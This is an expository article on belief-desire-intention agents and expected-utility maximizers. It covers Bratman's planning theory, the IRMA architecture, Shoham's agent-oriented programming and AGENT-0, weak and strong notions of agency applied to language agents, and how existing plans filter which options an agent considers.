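# Belief-desire-intention agents and expected-utility maximizers

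## Why some researchers modeled agents by their intentions

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program or robot designed with explicit beliefs about how the world is, desires about how it should be, and intentions. An intention is a plan, or part of one, that the agent has committed to carrying out. Each intention limits what the agent considers next, and most of the model's distinctive features follow from this limit. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, developed the underlying account of human planning in the 1980s, and computer scientists began turning it into software before the decade ended.

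Economists, decision theorists and many AI researchers use the expected-utility maximizer as their standard model of an agent. It picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest total utility when weighted by probability. Researchers developed the BDI model partly in response to this model.

### The expected-utility rule

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when you cannot be sure what your choice will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the expected utility of an act $A$ as

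$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $O$ is the set of possible outcomes and $o$ is any one of them. $U(o)$, the utility of $o$, measures how much the agent prefers that outcome. $P_A(o)$ is the probability of $o$ if the agent does $A$. The agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products ($\sum$ means "sum"). It does the same for every other act and picks the act with the highest total.

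In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it whatever the weather (utility 5). Without it, she gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and walks dry and unburdened if it doesn't (utility 10).

| Act | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
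| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

So she should take it. The size of the numbers matters as well as their order. Suppose getting wet has utility 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and walking unburdened 8. She ranks the outcomes exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 4.4 against 4 for taking it, and the verdict flips. (Nothing here requires selfishness. An agent can attach its highest utility to giving its money away.)

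The calculation requires a list of acts that covers everything the agent could do, without overlap, a similar list of outcomes, and a number for every outcome. Someone must also have drawn up the list of acts beforehand. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that decision theorists take the competing alternatives as given, which means the agent has already figured out how to do each of them. The formula also has no term for the time the agent spends calculating, and it leaves out any change in circumstances, such as the weather, during that time.

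None of this has led philosophers to abandon the rule. A companion entry on its rivals, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022), describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing means to one's ends. The entry lists four major challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. It does not list the time needed to calculate expected utility, which was the difficulty that Bratman and his collaborators in AI cared about.

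### Intentions as commitments

Bratman set out his planning theory in the book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), after a series of papers in the early 1980s. Philosophers of action commonly started from things people do intentionally. On this approach, when a man raises his arm to hail a cab, his intention is just his desire for a cab, his belief that raising his arm will get him one, and the link between these and the movement. Bratman started instead from intentions about the future, where there is no movement yet to explain. *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, his 1992 summary of the theory, gives the example of a traveler at a hotel who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening.

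The traveler might also simply want very much to be home. But people often want to do something, are able to do it, and never try. An intention normally controls what a person does when the time comes. If the traveler plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will at least try to take one. An intention is also not just the strongest desire. Bratman (1984) observed in *Two Faces of Intention* that people sometimes settle on one of several options that attract them equally. If the cab and the bus look equally good to the traveler, he can still pick the cab, and he then intends to take it although he wants it no more than before.

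Consistency separates the two states as well. Someone can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one, and be guilty of nothing. If he *intends* to do both while knowing this, Bratman argued, he is irrational. The traveler, likewise, may want to catch his flight and want to stay for a long dinner in town that same evening. He cannot sensibly plan on both. His intentions have to fit together, and they have to fit with his beliefs, because a plan that he believes to be impossible is useless for organizing a weekend. (Philosophers still dispute whether a suitable bundle of beliefs and desires could do the same job.)

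Bratman called what an intention adds "commitment", and in the BDI literature the word covers an intention's resistance to reconsideration. This resistance has limits, since the traveler has to think again if he learns that there is no flight on Sunday. Donald Davidson, whose work shaped the belief-and-desire approach, had compared an intention about the future to an interim report. He meant that it is a judgment about what is desirable given what one now knows, and that one has no general reason to act on it if it turns out to be wrong. Bratman thought the comparison misleading, because a traveler who treated his plans this way would reopen them whenever his information changed, and they would be of little use to him or to anyone waiting for him.

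The commitment shows up mainly in the traveler's later reasoning, where Bratman and colleagues gave plans three roles.

One role of an intention is to raise the question of how to carry it out. A traveler who intends to fly on Sunday still has to decide how to get from the hotel to the airport. He can put off that decision, but he has to make it while there is still time to reach the plane. Working out how to achieve something already intended is called means-end reasoning, and the intention supplies its topic. The traveler thinks about limousines, cabs and buses instead of everything a person could do in that city on a Sunday.

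Plans also rule out conflicting options. An afternoon limousine would get him to the airport, but he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he can reject the limousine without comparing its price or comfort with the alternatives. He could still take the cab or the bus after the meeting, so he deliberates between them, weighing speed and convenience against cost. Expected-utility theory describes this kind of weighing, but here it covers only the two options that his earlier plans allow. Bratman called the way plans rule out options a "filter of admissibility", and the 1988 paper made it a component of a proposed software architecture.

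Plans also support expectations. Because the traveler intends to fly on Sunday, he can assume he will be in San Francisco that night and agree to an appointment there on Monday morning. His spouse can plan to meet him off the plane. A strong wish to be home would not give either of them enough reason to make these plans. Bratman and colleagues said they would concentrate on the other two roles, and this third one gets less attention in their design.

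### What limited time and knowledge have to do with it

Bratman gave two reasons why people plan ahead rather than "just cross our bridges when we come to them." Deliberation takes time and other resources, which are often scarce at the moment of action, so it helps to settle some things beforehand. People also need to coordinate with each other and to coordinate their own activities over the day.

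In work on machines, the first answer got most of the attention. Bratman and colleagues, crediting the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, described real agents as resource-bounded, meaning that their reasoning takes time and the world can change while they reason. If the traveler has no plans at five o'clock on Sunday, he might try to find the best possible evening by listing his options, working out how to do each, assigning probabilities and utilities, and calculating each option's expected utility. By the time he has ranked them, the airport bus has left and the ranking is out of date. He can start over, but the second calculation has the same problem. A more thorough calculation is worse, because the longer it takes, the more likely it is that one of its assumptions has become false. If he has already decided on the flight and the friend, he only has to think about the ride, and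 he can finish in time.

The AI planning programs of the period could construct a sequence of actions leading to a goal, which decision theory did not address. However, they typically did so before acting, on the assumption that the world would not change until the plan was ready. Some systems could monitor execution and replan when something went wrong, but according to Bratman and colleagues, they relied on the same assumption during replanning.

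A faster computer would ease the shortage of time, but agents still could not foresee everything that will happen, so a highly detailed plan for the distant future is mostly wasted effort. Martha Pollack, who co-wrote the 1988 paper, explained in a panel discussion, Georgeff, Pell and colleagues' *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (1999), that such planning can also do harm. An agent that always formed complete plans would over-commit, and would then reject too many later options as incompatible. If the traveler had decided on Thursday to take the afternoon limousine, his friend's suggestion on Saturday that they meet would have clashed with a detail he had no need to settle yet. It makes more sense for him to commit to the flight but leave the ride open, and to be ready to revise even the flight if the news is bad enough.

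The argument from limited resources shows that an agent in a changing world needs some way to limit what it thinks about. It doesn't show that intentions are the only way, or the best one, and in the 1999 discussion Pollack described them as possibly one mechanism among many. The 1988 paper had already listed alternatives, such as compiling an agent's knowledge ahead of time so that it would not have to manipulate explicit symbols while acting, and applying decision theory to the reasoning process itself. The argument from coordination is stronger in one respect, since the traveler's spouse needs to know when to be at the airport no matter how quickly the traveler can think.

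### From philosophy to software

The idea first passed from philosophy to AI among people who worked near each other. When the 1988 paper appeared in *Computational Intelligence*, Bratman was in Stanford's philosophy department, and David Israel and Pollack worked at the Artificial Intelligence Center of SRI International, a research institute in nearby Menlo Park. All three belonged to the Center for the Study of Language and Information. Researchers came to call their design IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-Bounded Machine Architecture. Pollack later remarked that Bratman had approached the problem from the opposite direction. He had asked why people form intentions and plans at all and concluded that doing so focuses their reasoning, while someone building a program started from the need for focus.

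In 1987 Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky published the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), developed at SRI. *Planning Agents*, a paper on another architecture named OSCAR, describes PRS as the first implemented BDI architecture. By the mid-1990s Georgeff was working with Anand Rao at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne. Rao and Georgeff (1995) presented the BDI agent at the first International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems, a meeting of researchers who study how several autonomous programs act in a shared environment. They described the agent as a system with informational, motivational and deliberative states, and cited Bratman's book for the claim that these states are critical when resources for deliberation are limited.

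In 1999 Georgeff and colleagues described the BDI model as possibly the best known and best studied model of practical reasoning agents in their research community. They credited its mix of respectable philosophy, running systems and formal logic, along with applications such as fault diagnosis for the space shuttle. They also conceded that the model might be getting dated, since its principles had hardly changed since the mid-1980s. Pollack cautioned that a programmer can use PRS and store things under the heading "intentions" without making them restrict what the program considers. Bratman claimed that intentions do impose this restriction, but a system without it can still be a BDI system in the loose sense.

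The textbook that became the standard introduction to AI defined rationality by expected performance instead of intentions. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) defined an ideal rational agent as one that always does whatever it expects to maximize its performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge. A later edition drops the word "ideal" but otherwise keeps the definition almost unchanged. Outside observers impose the performance measure, and the agent need not represent it, just as a calculator's square-root routine doesn't represent the goal of accuracy. A designer is therefore free to put beliefs, desires and intentions inside the agent. But Russell and Norvig made rationality depend only on the measure, the percepts, the agent's knowledge and the available actions, and not on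 computing time. A BDI agent that passes over a better option because it conflicts with an existing plan therefore fails the definition, however long it would have taken to evaluate that option.

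## Weak and strong notions of agency, and programming with mental states

Russell and Norvig judged an agent by its results and left its internal design to the programmer. Other researchers in the mid-1990s were asking which programs deserved the name "agent", since people were applying it to robots, e-mail assistants and ordinary background processes. In *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeated Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for agent researchers, just as "what is intelligence?" is for the rest of AI. They distinguished a weak usage of the word, which most people could accept, from a stronger one that was more open to dispute, and did not try to settle on a single definition.

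An agent in the weak sense is a computer system with four properties. Autonomy means that it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. Social ability means that it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through a communication language. Reactivity means that it perceives its environment and responds promptly to changes. Pro-activeness means that it also takes the initiative to pursue goals.

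The strong notion keeps these four properties and adds that someone conceives of the system or builds it using concepts we normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Either is enough, but describing a program as having beliefs is much easier than writing one that has them as working parts.

Neither notion refers to utility. Wooldridge and Jennings put rationality in a separate list of attributes that people sometimes discuss, along with the ability to move around a network. They define it only as acting to achieve one's goals, and not acting to prevent oneself from achieving them, as far as one's beliefs permit. So an expected-utility maximizer might not be an agent in the weak sense. For example, it isn't reactive if it always finds the best action too late to take it.

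### A thermostat, a mail program and a language agent

A thermostat can run for years without anyone touching it, and it responds promptly to the temperature, but it does worse on the other two properties. Its only message is an on-or-off signal to the furnace, which hardly amounts to a communication language. It takes no initiative beyond switching the heat, though one could say that it pursues the goal of a comfortable room. It therefore meets only about half of the weak notion's requirements, and it also fails the strong notion, which includes them all.

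A program that only sorts incoming mail by importance is in much the same position. Wooldridge and Jennings imagined a more capable assistant that has all four properties. It confers with other people's assistants about an article and fetches a related technical report before its user asks for one. When a message arrives accepting the user's conference paper, the assistant interrupts her and starts looking up travel options without being asked.

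Whether a program was built from mental concepts depends on its code. A programmer could write a rule that searches for flights whenever a message contains the word "accepted". She could instead have the program store a belief that the user's paper was accepted and a goal that the user attend the conference, then infer that the user needs a flight. When the acceptance arrives, the user might see no difference between the two programs.

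A language agent, a program that repeatedly calls a large language model to plan and act toward a goal, could do the same errand today. It would read the message, search for flights, write to a hotel in English, and try another date if a fare disappeared. It appears to have the four properties too, although researchers dispute how much autonomy it has. People readily describe such programs as wanting and believing things, which is enough for the strong notion on the loose reading of "or". On the stricter reading, someone would have to find the beliefs and goals in the program.

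### When it makes sense to say that a machine believes something

The loose reading invites the objection that talk of a machine's beliefs is just anthropomorphism. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had already answered this objection in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it.

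McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. He admitted that nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat, and he chose the example partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. But he found the description useful when it got too hot upstairs in his home. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were too cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. The fault turned out to be a stuck valve instead, but the question had given him two things to check.

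Ascribing beliefs to software is more useful when the software is complicated. McCarthy's example was a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If it doesn't run someone's program, perhaps it believes that the user has used up his quota or has just had his turn. A repairer can test these guesses without knowing much about the code.

McCarthy gave three reasons to ascribe beliefs to a program even when someone has its complete listing and could, in principle, simulate it without mentioning beliefs. The program's state at a given moment is usually hard to observe, the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations would yield a general statement about the program's behavior. He also held that the ascribed beliefs should be as consistent as possible, change sensibly as information comes in, and explain the machine's behavior as doing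 what it believes will achieve its goals. Other things being equal, fewer beliefs are better, which rules out ascribing any to a stone.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar position. In his terms, we take the "intentional stance" toward a system when we treat it as rational, ascribe beliefs and desires to it, and predict its behavior from these. We usually take a "design stance" toward simpler machines and predict their behavior from what they are built to do. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, gives the example of a toaster, which we expect to make toast when we put bread in and press the lever. When the Go champion Lee Sedol played against the program AlphaGo, he couldn't predict its moves that way. He had to ask what a rational opponent who was trying to win would do. He could do this even though AlphaGo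 contained no structures corresponding to beliefs or intentions.

The intentional stance can be applied to nearly everything. Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, pointed out that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description gains us nothing, because we already have a simpler mechanical explanation. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserved the word "agent" for a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. This excludes the light switch, but it makes agency depend partly on how well the observer understands the machine.

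Building a system out of mental states differs from ascribing them to it, because the programmer stores a belief in memory and the program consults it when choosing what to do. An engineer can then read the belief, correct it, and watch the behavior change, which nobody could do with the beliefs Lee ascribed to AlphaGo. McCarthy had proposed such a program in 1959, one that would store information as sentences and act on what it inferred from them. He conceded that it would be somewhat embarrassing if his criteria for ascribing beliefs favored an entirely different set from the one the programmer had put in.

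In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham (1993) set three conditions for labeling part of a program a "belief". There should be a precise theory of the mental state that roughly matches common sense, the component should demonstrably obey that theory, and the theory should be useful for analyzing or designing the machine. Otherwise, he wrote, one might as well call the component "F112". Pollack later warned about this kind of failure, in which a program has intentions in name only.

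However, a system that passes the test may not have everything the ordinary word suggests. Bridewell observes that if you know a person's plan, you can predict which objects and events will matter to her while she carries it out. A BDI system may lack this connection, even if it is based on a proper logic of intention.

### Agent-oriented programming

Shoham wanted mental states in the programming language itself. He presented the result, agent-oriented programming, as a special case of object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of "objects" that hold data and respond to messages from one another. The programmer of an object can choose any data and any messages. Agent-oriented programming restricts both:

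| | Object-oriented | Agent-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | Object | Agent |
| State of the unit | Anything | Beliefs, commitments, capabilities, choices |
| Types of message | Anything | Inform, request, offer, promise, decline and so on |
| Constraints on responses | None | Honesty, consistency and so on |

The message types come from speech act theory, a part of the philosophy of language that classifies utterances by what a speaker does in making them. Shoham's choice of mental states was less conventional. He took belief and obligation as basic, along with capability, which he did not count as strictly mental. He wrote

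$$\mathrm{OBL}^{t}_{a,b}\,\varphi$$

for the statement that at time $t$ agent $a$ has an obligation to agent $b$ that $\varphi$ should hold, where $\varphi$ might be that a particular car body gets welded by noon. A decision is then just an obligation to oneself:

$$\mathrm{DEC}^{t}_{a}\,\varphi \;=\; \mathrm{OBL}^{t}_{a,a}\,\varphi$$

Shoham also called obligations "commitments", a word Bratman used differently. He required an agent's beliefs and its obligations each to be internally consistent. He also required good faith, meaning that an agent takes on an obligation only if it believes it can and will fulfill it.

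His group implemented a first language on these lines, AGENT-0. An AGENT-0 agent keeps separate databases of beliefs, commitments and capabilities. The programmer supplies the capabilities, the initial beliefs, the interval at which the program runs its cycle, and a list of commitment rules. Each rule has a condition on incoming messages, a condition on the agent's mental state, and one or more pairs that name an action and the agent to whom it is owed. Shoham's simplest example is

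```
(COMMIT (?a REQUEST ?action)
        (B (now (myfriend ?a)))
        (?a ?action))
```

Terms beginning with a question mark are variables, and `B` stands for belief. If anyone requests an action and the agent believes that this party is currently a friend, the agent commits to that party to perform the action. The programmer needn't know the actions in advance, because most of them arrive in other agents' messages.

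The interpreter, the program that runs these rules, repeatedly updates the agent's mental state and then carries out whatever is due. In Shoham's example, an airline's booking agent confirms a reservation by committing itself to issue a boarding pass. The agent believes that flight 293, the 10:00 from San Francisco to New York on 18 April, has three seats left. On 1 March, a passenger named Smith requests a boarding pass for that flight.

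1. The interpreter reads the message and updates the agent's beliefs. If Smith had informed the agent of a fact, the interpreter would have added it and deleted any belief that contradicted it, since AGENT-0 agents believe whatever anyone tells them. It would also have removed any commitment to an action that the agent could no longer perform. A request changes no beliefs, so nothing happens here.
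2. The interpreter compares the message with the commitment rules. One of them covers requests for boarding passes, and its mental condition requires that the flight have more than zero seats and that the agent not already owe anyone a pass for Smith at the same departure time. Both hold. The interpreter also checks that the agent is capable of the actions and hasn't committed itself to refrain from them.
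3. It adds two commitments. The agent now owes Smith a boarding pass, to be issued an hour before departure, and owes itself a reduction of the seat count by one at the next tick of the clock.
4. It carries out any commitments whose time has come. Neither of the new ones is due yet, so the cycle ends.

Shortly afterwards the seat count drops to two. The other commitment stays in the database for seven weeks. At 9:00 on 18 April, Smith informs the agent that he is at the airport, the agent believes him, and it issues the pass. If he hadn't turned up, the condition attached to that action would have failed and he would have got no pass. Smith had first asked for the 8:30 flight, which was full. No rule applied to that request, so the agent took on no commitment. It didn't tell him this, and he had to send a separate query to find out.

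The agent never compares Smith with other customers or checks whether the seat could sell for more. Shoham deliberately left out motivation, and assumed nothing about the agent's rationality except that its beliefs, obligations and capabilities are consistent. He named probability and utility as natural extensions. He also assumed that each cycle would finish before the next was due to start, so the agent doesn't face the shortage of time that had led Bratman and his colleagues to include intentions.

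### Obligations to others and intentions of one's own

The booking agent's main commitment is to Smith, whereas the intentions in Bratman's theory belong to the agent who forms them. The traveler who intends to fly home on Sunday may have promised nobody anything, but his intention still rules out a long dinner that evening.

Obligations can rule out options too. In another of Shoham's scenarios, a welding robot named Calvin has promised to weld ten car bodies for Alfred, who handles a factory's regular orders. Brenda, who handles special orders, asks it to commit to four more cars that day. Calvin refuses because this conflicts with its commitment to Alfred. In AGENT-0, though, the programmer has to anticipate such conflicts and write them into the conditions on rules and capabilities. Shoham's example is a robot that can rotate its wheelbase only if it has no commitment to service the wheelbase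 at the same time.

The two kinds of state also end differently. An obligation in Shoham's theory lapses when the other party releases the agent or the agent realizes that it can no longer fulfill it. Calvin cannot release itself, so Brenda asks Alfred to let the robot off. He declines, and she has to go to the factory's coordinating program, which orders Calvin to weld two of her cars first. An agent's decisions are obligations to itself, so they stand until it cancels them, which it can do whenever it likes. Bratman's traveler is in between. Nobody else has to release him from his plan to fly, but he can't sensibly reopen it at will. Shoham's theory gives little guidance on when an agent should change its own decisions.

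AGENT-0 also allows commitments only to actions that the agent can perform directly, so commitments have no means-end reasoning to guide. The Procedural Reasoning System and the later language AgentSpeak came closer to Bratman's account of intention, because they let a program adopt a goal and then select a plan for it.

Shoham's approach has an advantage when several parties have to rely on each other. Smith can ask the booking agent what it has committed to do for him and get an answer. Shoham started from this kind of coordination, which was a lesser concern in IRMA.

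### Is "agentic AI" a new name for old work?

Around 2023, developers began building programs that call large language models in a loop, and some companies started selling them as "agentic AI". Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that this label renames the intelligent agents and multi-agent systems that researchers had studied for decades. He takes an example from IBM in which an "agentic" system manages a home's energy use by coordinating separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances. Botti says this is a multi-agent system and should be called one.

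Botti's objection is partly practical, since developers who think the subject is new won't look for earlier results. For instance, language agents that work together mostly exchange improvised instructions in ordinary language, and some early experiments ended with agents stuck in a loop, asking each other questions. Researchers in the 1990s had developed message formats based on speech acts, much as Shoham had done, and an industry body began issuing standards for agent communication in 1996. Some of this would plausibly help, but Botti offers no test in which a language-model system improved after adopting the older methods.

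He claims that the concepts carry over from earlier work but concedes that the engineering of language-model agents is new. A hand-built BDI agent can use only the plans in its library, while a program built on a language model can break an arbitrary instruction into steps. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) puts it more mildly, calling these systems a recent development that also builds on decades of research.

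Botti bases the continuity on the four properties of the weak notion, which he says the new systems still have to deal with. But he also uses a thermostat to illustrate how an agent perceives, decides and acts. If the concept is broad enough to include a thermostat, it isn't surprising that it also includes a language agent. The individual properties are more informative than whether a system counts as an agent.

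Social ability is the easiest property to grant to a single language agent, since it can converse with people and other programs. However, *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) reports the view that many systems made of several language models lack true multi-agent characteristics. Language agents also react to what they find, although *From Language to Action* (2025) notes that reasoning in text causes delays. The weak notion requires timely responses, so a minute's delay is acceptable when booking a hotel but counts against an agent in fast-moving tasks such as steering a car.

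The same review credits language models with pro-activeness because they can plan and set goals "when asked". Despite the apparent contradiction, this fits the 1995 definition, which doesn't restrict where goals come from. The assistant in Wooldridge and Jennings's scenario was also working for somebody. Once a user has asked a language agent to look after her conference travel, it can take the initiative within that goal by noticing a canceled flight and finding another without a further request.

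Autonomy is the most contested of the four properties. *Contemporary Agent Technology* argues that genuine autonomy is harder to achieve because language models rely on prompts and may behave differently from one run to the next. Such variation makes a program harder to control, but it doesn't seem to show that the program needs a person to intervene. Reliance on prompts does count against a bare language model, which produces nothing until it receives input. In a language agent, however, the surrounding program writes most of the prompts, using the results of the previous step. Autonomy is a property of the whole loop of model and program, and a loop that runs for hours without help satisfies this part of the weak notion better than many programs of the 1990s did.

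So Botti is largely right that the old definition covers the new systems, at least where they run in a loop with access to tools. This is partly because the definition requires so little. An agent in the weak sense has to pursue goals, but it doesn't have to keep the plan it just chose or let that plan limit what it considers next. A language agent could make a new plan at every step, drop it at the next, and still have all four properties.

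## How existing plans limit what an agent considers

An agent that makes a new plan at every step gains little from planning. In the architecture that Bratman and colleagues proposed in 1988, later called IRMA, the plans an agent has already adopted largely determine which new options it spends time on. The paper covers only the part of the agent that reasons about what to do, which it presents as a diagram of four information stores and four main processes that use them. It does not include an implementation.

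### What the agent stores

The agent has separate stores for its beliefs, its desires, and its intentions, which are organized into plans. In one of the paper's examples, a woman plans to lecture until noon, pick up a book at the bookstore on the way back, attend an afternoon meeting, and then collect her child from school.

The fourth store is the plan library, which contains recipes for which actions bring about which effects under which conditions. The lecturer knows that she can get a book by buying or borrowing it, even on days when she doesn't need one. Bratman and colleagues suggested that the library could be treated as part of her beliefs, and kept the word "plan" for what she has adopted.

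Only the plans an agent has adopted limit what she considers. The philosopher Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that a designer can treat intentions as special without settling whether they reduce to beliefs and desires. It is enough that intentions and desires plausibly play different roles in the agent's architecture.

### Two options on their way to a decision

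Suppose the lecturer has decided to read a certain book today but doesn't have a copy. The *means-end reasoner* takes this incomplete plan and returns ways to complete it, in this case going to the bookstore or the library. It can run at any time, but it must run once the plan is in danger of failing for lack of a means.

The *compatibility filter* receives the two options and checks them against her plans and beliefs. Both errands fit between the lecture and the meeting, so it passes both to *deliberation*, the process that weighs options against each other. Borrowing is free, but the bookstore is on her way. Deliberation produces an intention to go to the bookstore, which becomes part of her plan. This intention leaves open whether she will pay by Visa or MasterCard, which she can decide at the counter. If she had known the library was closed, only the bookstore would have passed the filter,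 and she would have had nothing to compare it with.

Bratman and colleagues didn't specify how an agent weighs its options during deliberation. Cariani assumes some kind of expected-value calculation. *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, which adapts IRMA to agents that converse, describes an evaluation based on desires "such as maximizing utility". An IRMA agent can therefore use the expected-utility rule at this stage.

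Now suppose that on her way back the lecturer sees a poster for a talk that afternoon, at the same time as her meeting. The *opportunity analyzer* generates the option of going. It takes changes she perceives in her surroundings and returns options for satisfying a desire or avoiding a threat. The means-end reasoner would not generate this option, because going to the talk isn't a means to anything she intends. The compatibility filter then rejects the option because the talk clashes with her meeting.

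Usually that settles the matter, and she never considers whether the talk would be better than the meeting. But the design also includes a *filter override*, which examines options in parallel with the compatibility filter. It lists conditions under which an option deserves attention despite a conflict. Suppose one condition covers speakers she has wanted to hear for years, and the poster names one of them. The override then sends both the talk and her intention to attend the meeting to deliberation, which may still favor the meeting.

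If it favors the talk, the lecturer may also have to change other parts of her plan that depend on the meeting. Cariani separates the question of when to reconsider an intention from that of how to revise the plan afterwards. In his example, someone has booked a train and a hotel for a Broadway show when a favorite artist announces a concert in the Washington area. She might reconsider and still choose the show. If she chooses the concert, she also has to drop her intention to stay in a New York hotel.

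A plan can also fail when no other option competes with it. If the bookstore is closed, the lecturer again has no way of getting the book, and the means-end reasoner looks for another. If somebody cancels the meeting, this may leave no gap in a larger plan, but she presumably had a desire that the meeting would have satisfied. If she still has that desire, a later opportunity may prompt new deliberation. Bratman and colleagues did not work out how an agent with limited resources would keep checking its plans for such failures.

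### Why plans have to be consistent, stable and partial

The filter compares options with existing plans, so those plans have to be consistent with one another for it to be useful. If the lecturer planned to attend both the meeting and the talk, the filter would not help her choose between them, since each would conflict with a plan she had already adopted.

Plans should also be stable, or the agent will deliberate about options the plans were supposed to exclude. And they should be partial, so that stability doesn't commit an agent with limited foresight to details it got wrong. The lecturer's plan is partial in two ways. She hasn't decided what to do between the meeting and the trip to the school, and she has settled some ends without settling the means.

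The filter rejects fewer options when a plan leaves the means open. If the lecturer plans only to buy the book, she can still consider spending all her cash on lunch, because she could pay for the book by card. That option would conflict with a plan to buy the book with cash.

Earlier planning programs, such as NOAH, also produced partial plans, but only as intermediate steps in building complete ones. Bratman and colleagues wanted the agent to start acting while its plan still had gaps. The agent then has to fill each gap before it is too late, a requirement they called means-end coherence. The lecturer can set off for the bookstore knowing her route only as far as the first corner, but she needs a way to pay by the time she reaches the counter.

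### What the filter costs and where it goes wrong

Filtering has to be much faster than deliberation. If checking an option took as long as weighing it, the agent would do better to skip the check and weigh every option.

Bratman and colleagues suggested reducing the computation by checking only for certain kinds of conflict, such as overlaps in time and place. For an important class of these cases, a known algorithm could do the check in polynomial time. The number of steps then grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of time intervals, so a busy schedule doesn't make the check impossibly slow. They also suggested using quick, fallible reasoning that would give a useful answer most of the time.

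A filter that uses little computation can make two kinds of mistake. It is "leaky" if it lets through options that are incompatible with the agent's plans. For example, a filter that compares only times and places would accept both a lunch that uses up the lecturer's cash and a later stop at a cash-only shop, because the two don't overlap, even though she would have no cash left to pay at the shop.

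A filter is "clogged" if it blocks options that are in fact compatible. Cariani describes someone who plans a bike trip for the weekend if it stays dry and a museum trip if it rains. These plans are compatible, because she will carry out only one of them. A filter that looked only at the calendar would see two plans for the same afternoon and reject the museum. (Cariani uses the example to make a different point, that people often think about options they may never need, so intentions don't focus deliberation quite as sharply as the 1988 paper suggested.)

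When the filter rejects too many options, the override can bring an option back for consideration. It doesn't help when the filter lets through an option that conflicts with the agent's existing plans, because it only affects options that the filter has rejected. The agent then has to notice the conflict while deliberating, or it ends up with plans that it can't carry out together.

### Wasted thought and missed chances

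Bratman and colleagues classified what can happen to a proposed option. If it passes the compatibility filter, the agent deliberates about it. They subdivided only the options that fail, according to whether the option triggers the override, whether deliberation changes the plan (or would have changed it), and whether the change is worth the time spent deliberating. They called the agent "cautious" when an incompatible option triggers the override and "bold" when it doesn't. Later researchers kept these terms, though Cariani objects that "stubborn" would better describe an agent that never reconsiders, since we might expect a bold person to change plans.

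Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. The first of Rosie's several jobs is to fix a terminal with a faulty display. Rosie assumes that the picture tube has burned out, as these tubes regularly do, so it decides to replace the tube and brings a new one. The paper then describes six things that could happen when Rosie arrives.

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Would thinking change the plan? | Would that be worth the time? | Result |
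|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Useful thought |
| The old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better than replacing it | Yes | Yes | No | Wasted thought |
| The old tube can be repaired, but it is likely to break again soon | Yes | No | No | Wasted thought |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | No | No | No | Time saved |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | Yes | Yes | Missed chance |
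| There is a spare tube, slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work | No | Yes | No | Time saved |

Rosie knows that turning up the contrast costs far less than a new tube, so briefly considering that option is worthwhile. Choosing between repair and replacement is more complicated. Even though Rosie makes the better choice, it ends up worse off than if it had replaced the tube without deliberating and started the next job sooner.

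In the last case, by contrast, Rosie installs the worse tube, although it would have chosen the better one if it had compared them. Bratman and colleagues did not consider this a flaw in the design, because comparing the tubes and then switching would have been worse overall than carrying on.

The two cases with a slightly better spare tube differ only in how much Rosie would lose by making the comparison. An override based only on the tube would treat them the same. To distinguish them, it would also have to estimate, with little computation, how long the comparison would take and what else Rosie had to do.

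The classification leaves out the time an agent can waste on options that pass the compatibility filter, as the lecturer would if she spent ten minutes choosing between the bookstore and the library when either would do. Neither the filter nor the override prevents this, so a designer also needs a way to limit deliberation itself.

### Why the override cannot be perfect

Ideally, Rosie would reconsider exactly when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change. Bratman and colleagues held that no architecture can guarantee this. They added that an agent that did so would be odd, because it would deliberate only when the new option was certain to win, and so could adopt the option without deliberating.

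Cariani makes the same point about the override. It has to predict the outcome of deliberation well enough to be useful, but if it always predicted correctly, the agent would not need to deliberate. An agent that uses this shortcut will therefore sometimes deliberate needlessly and sometimes miss opportunities.

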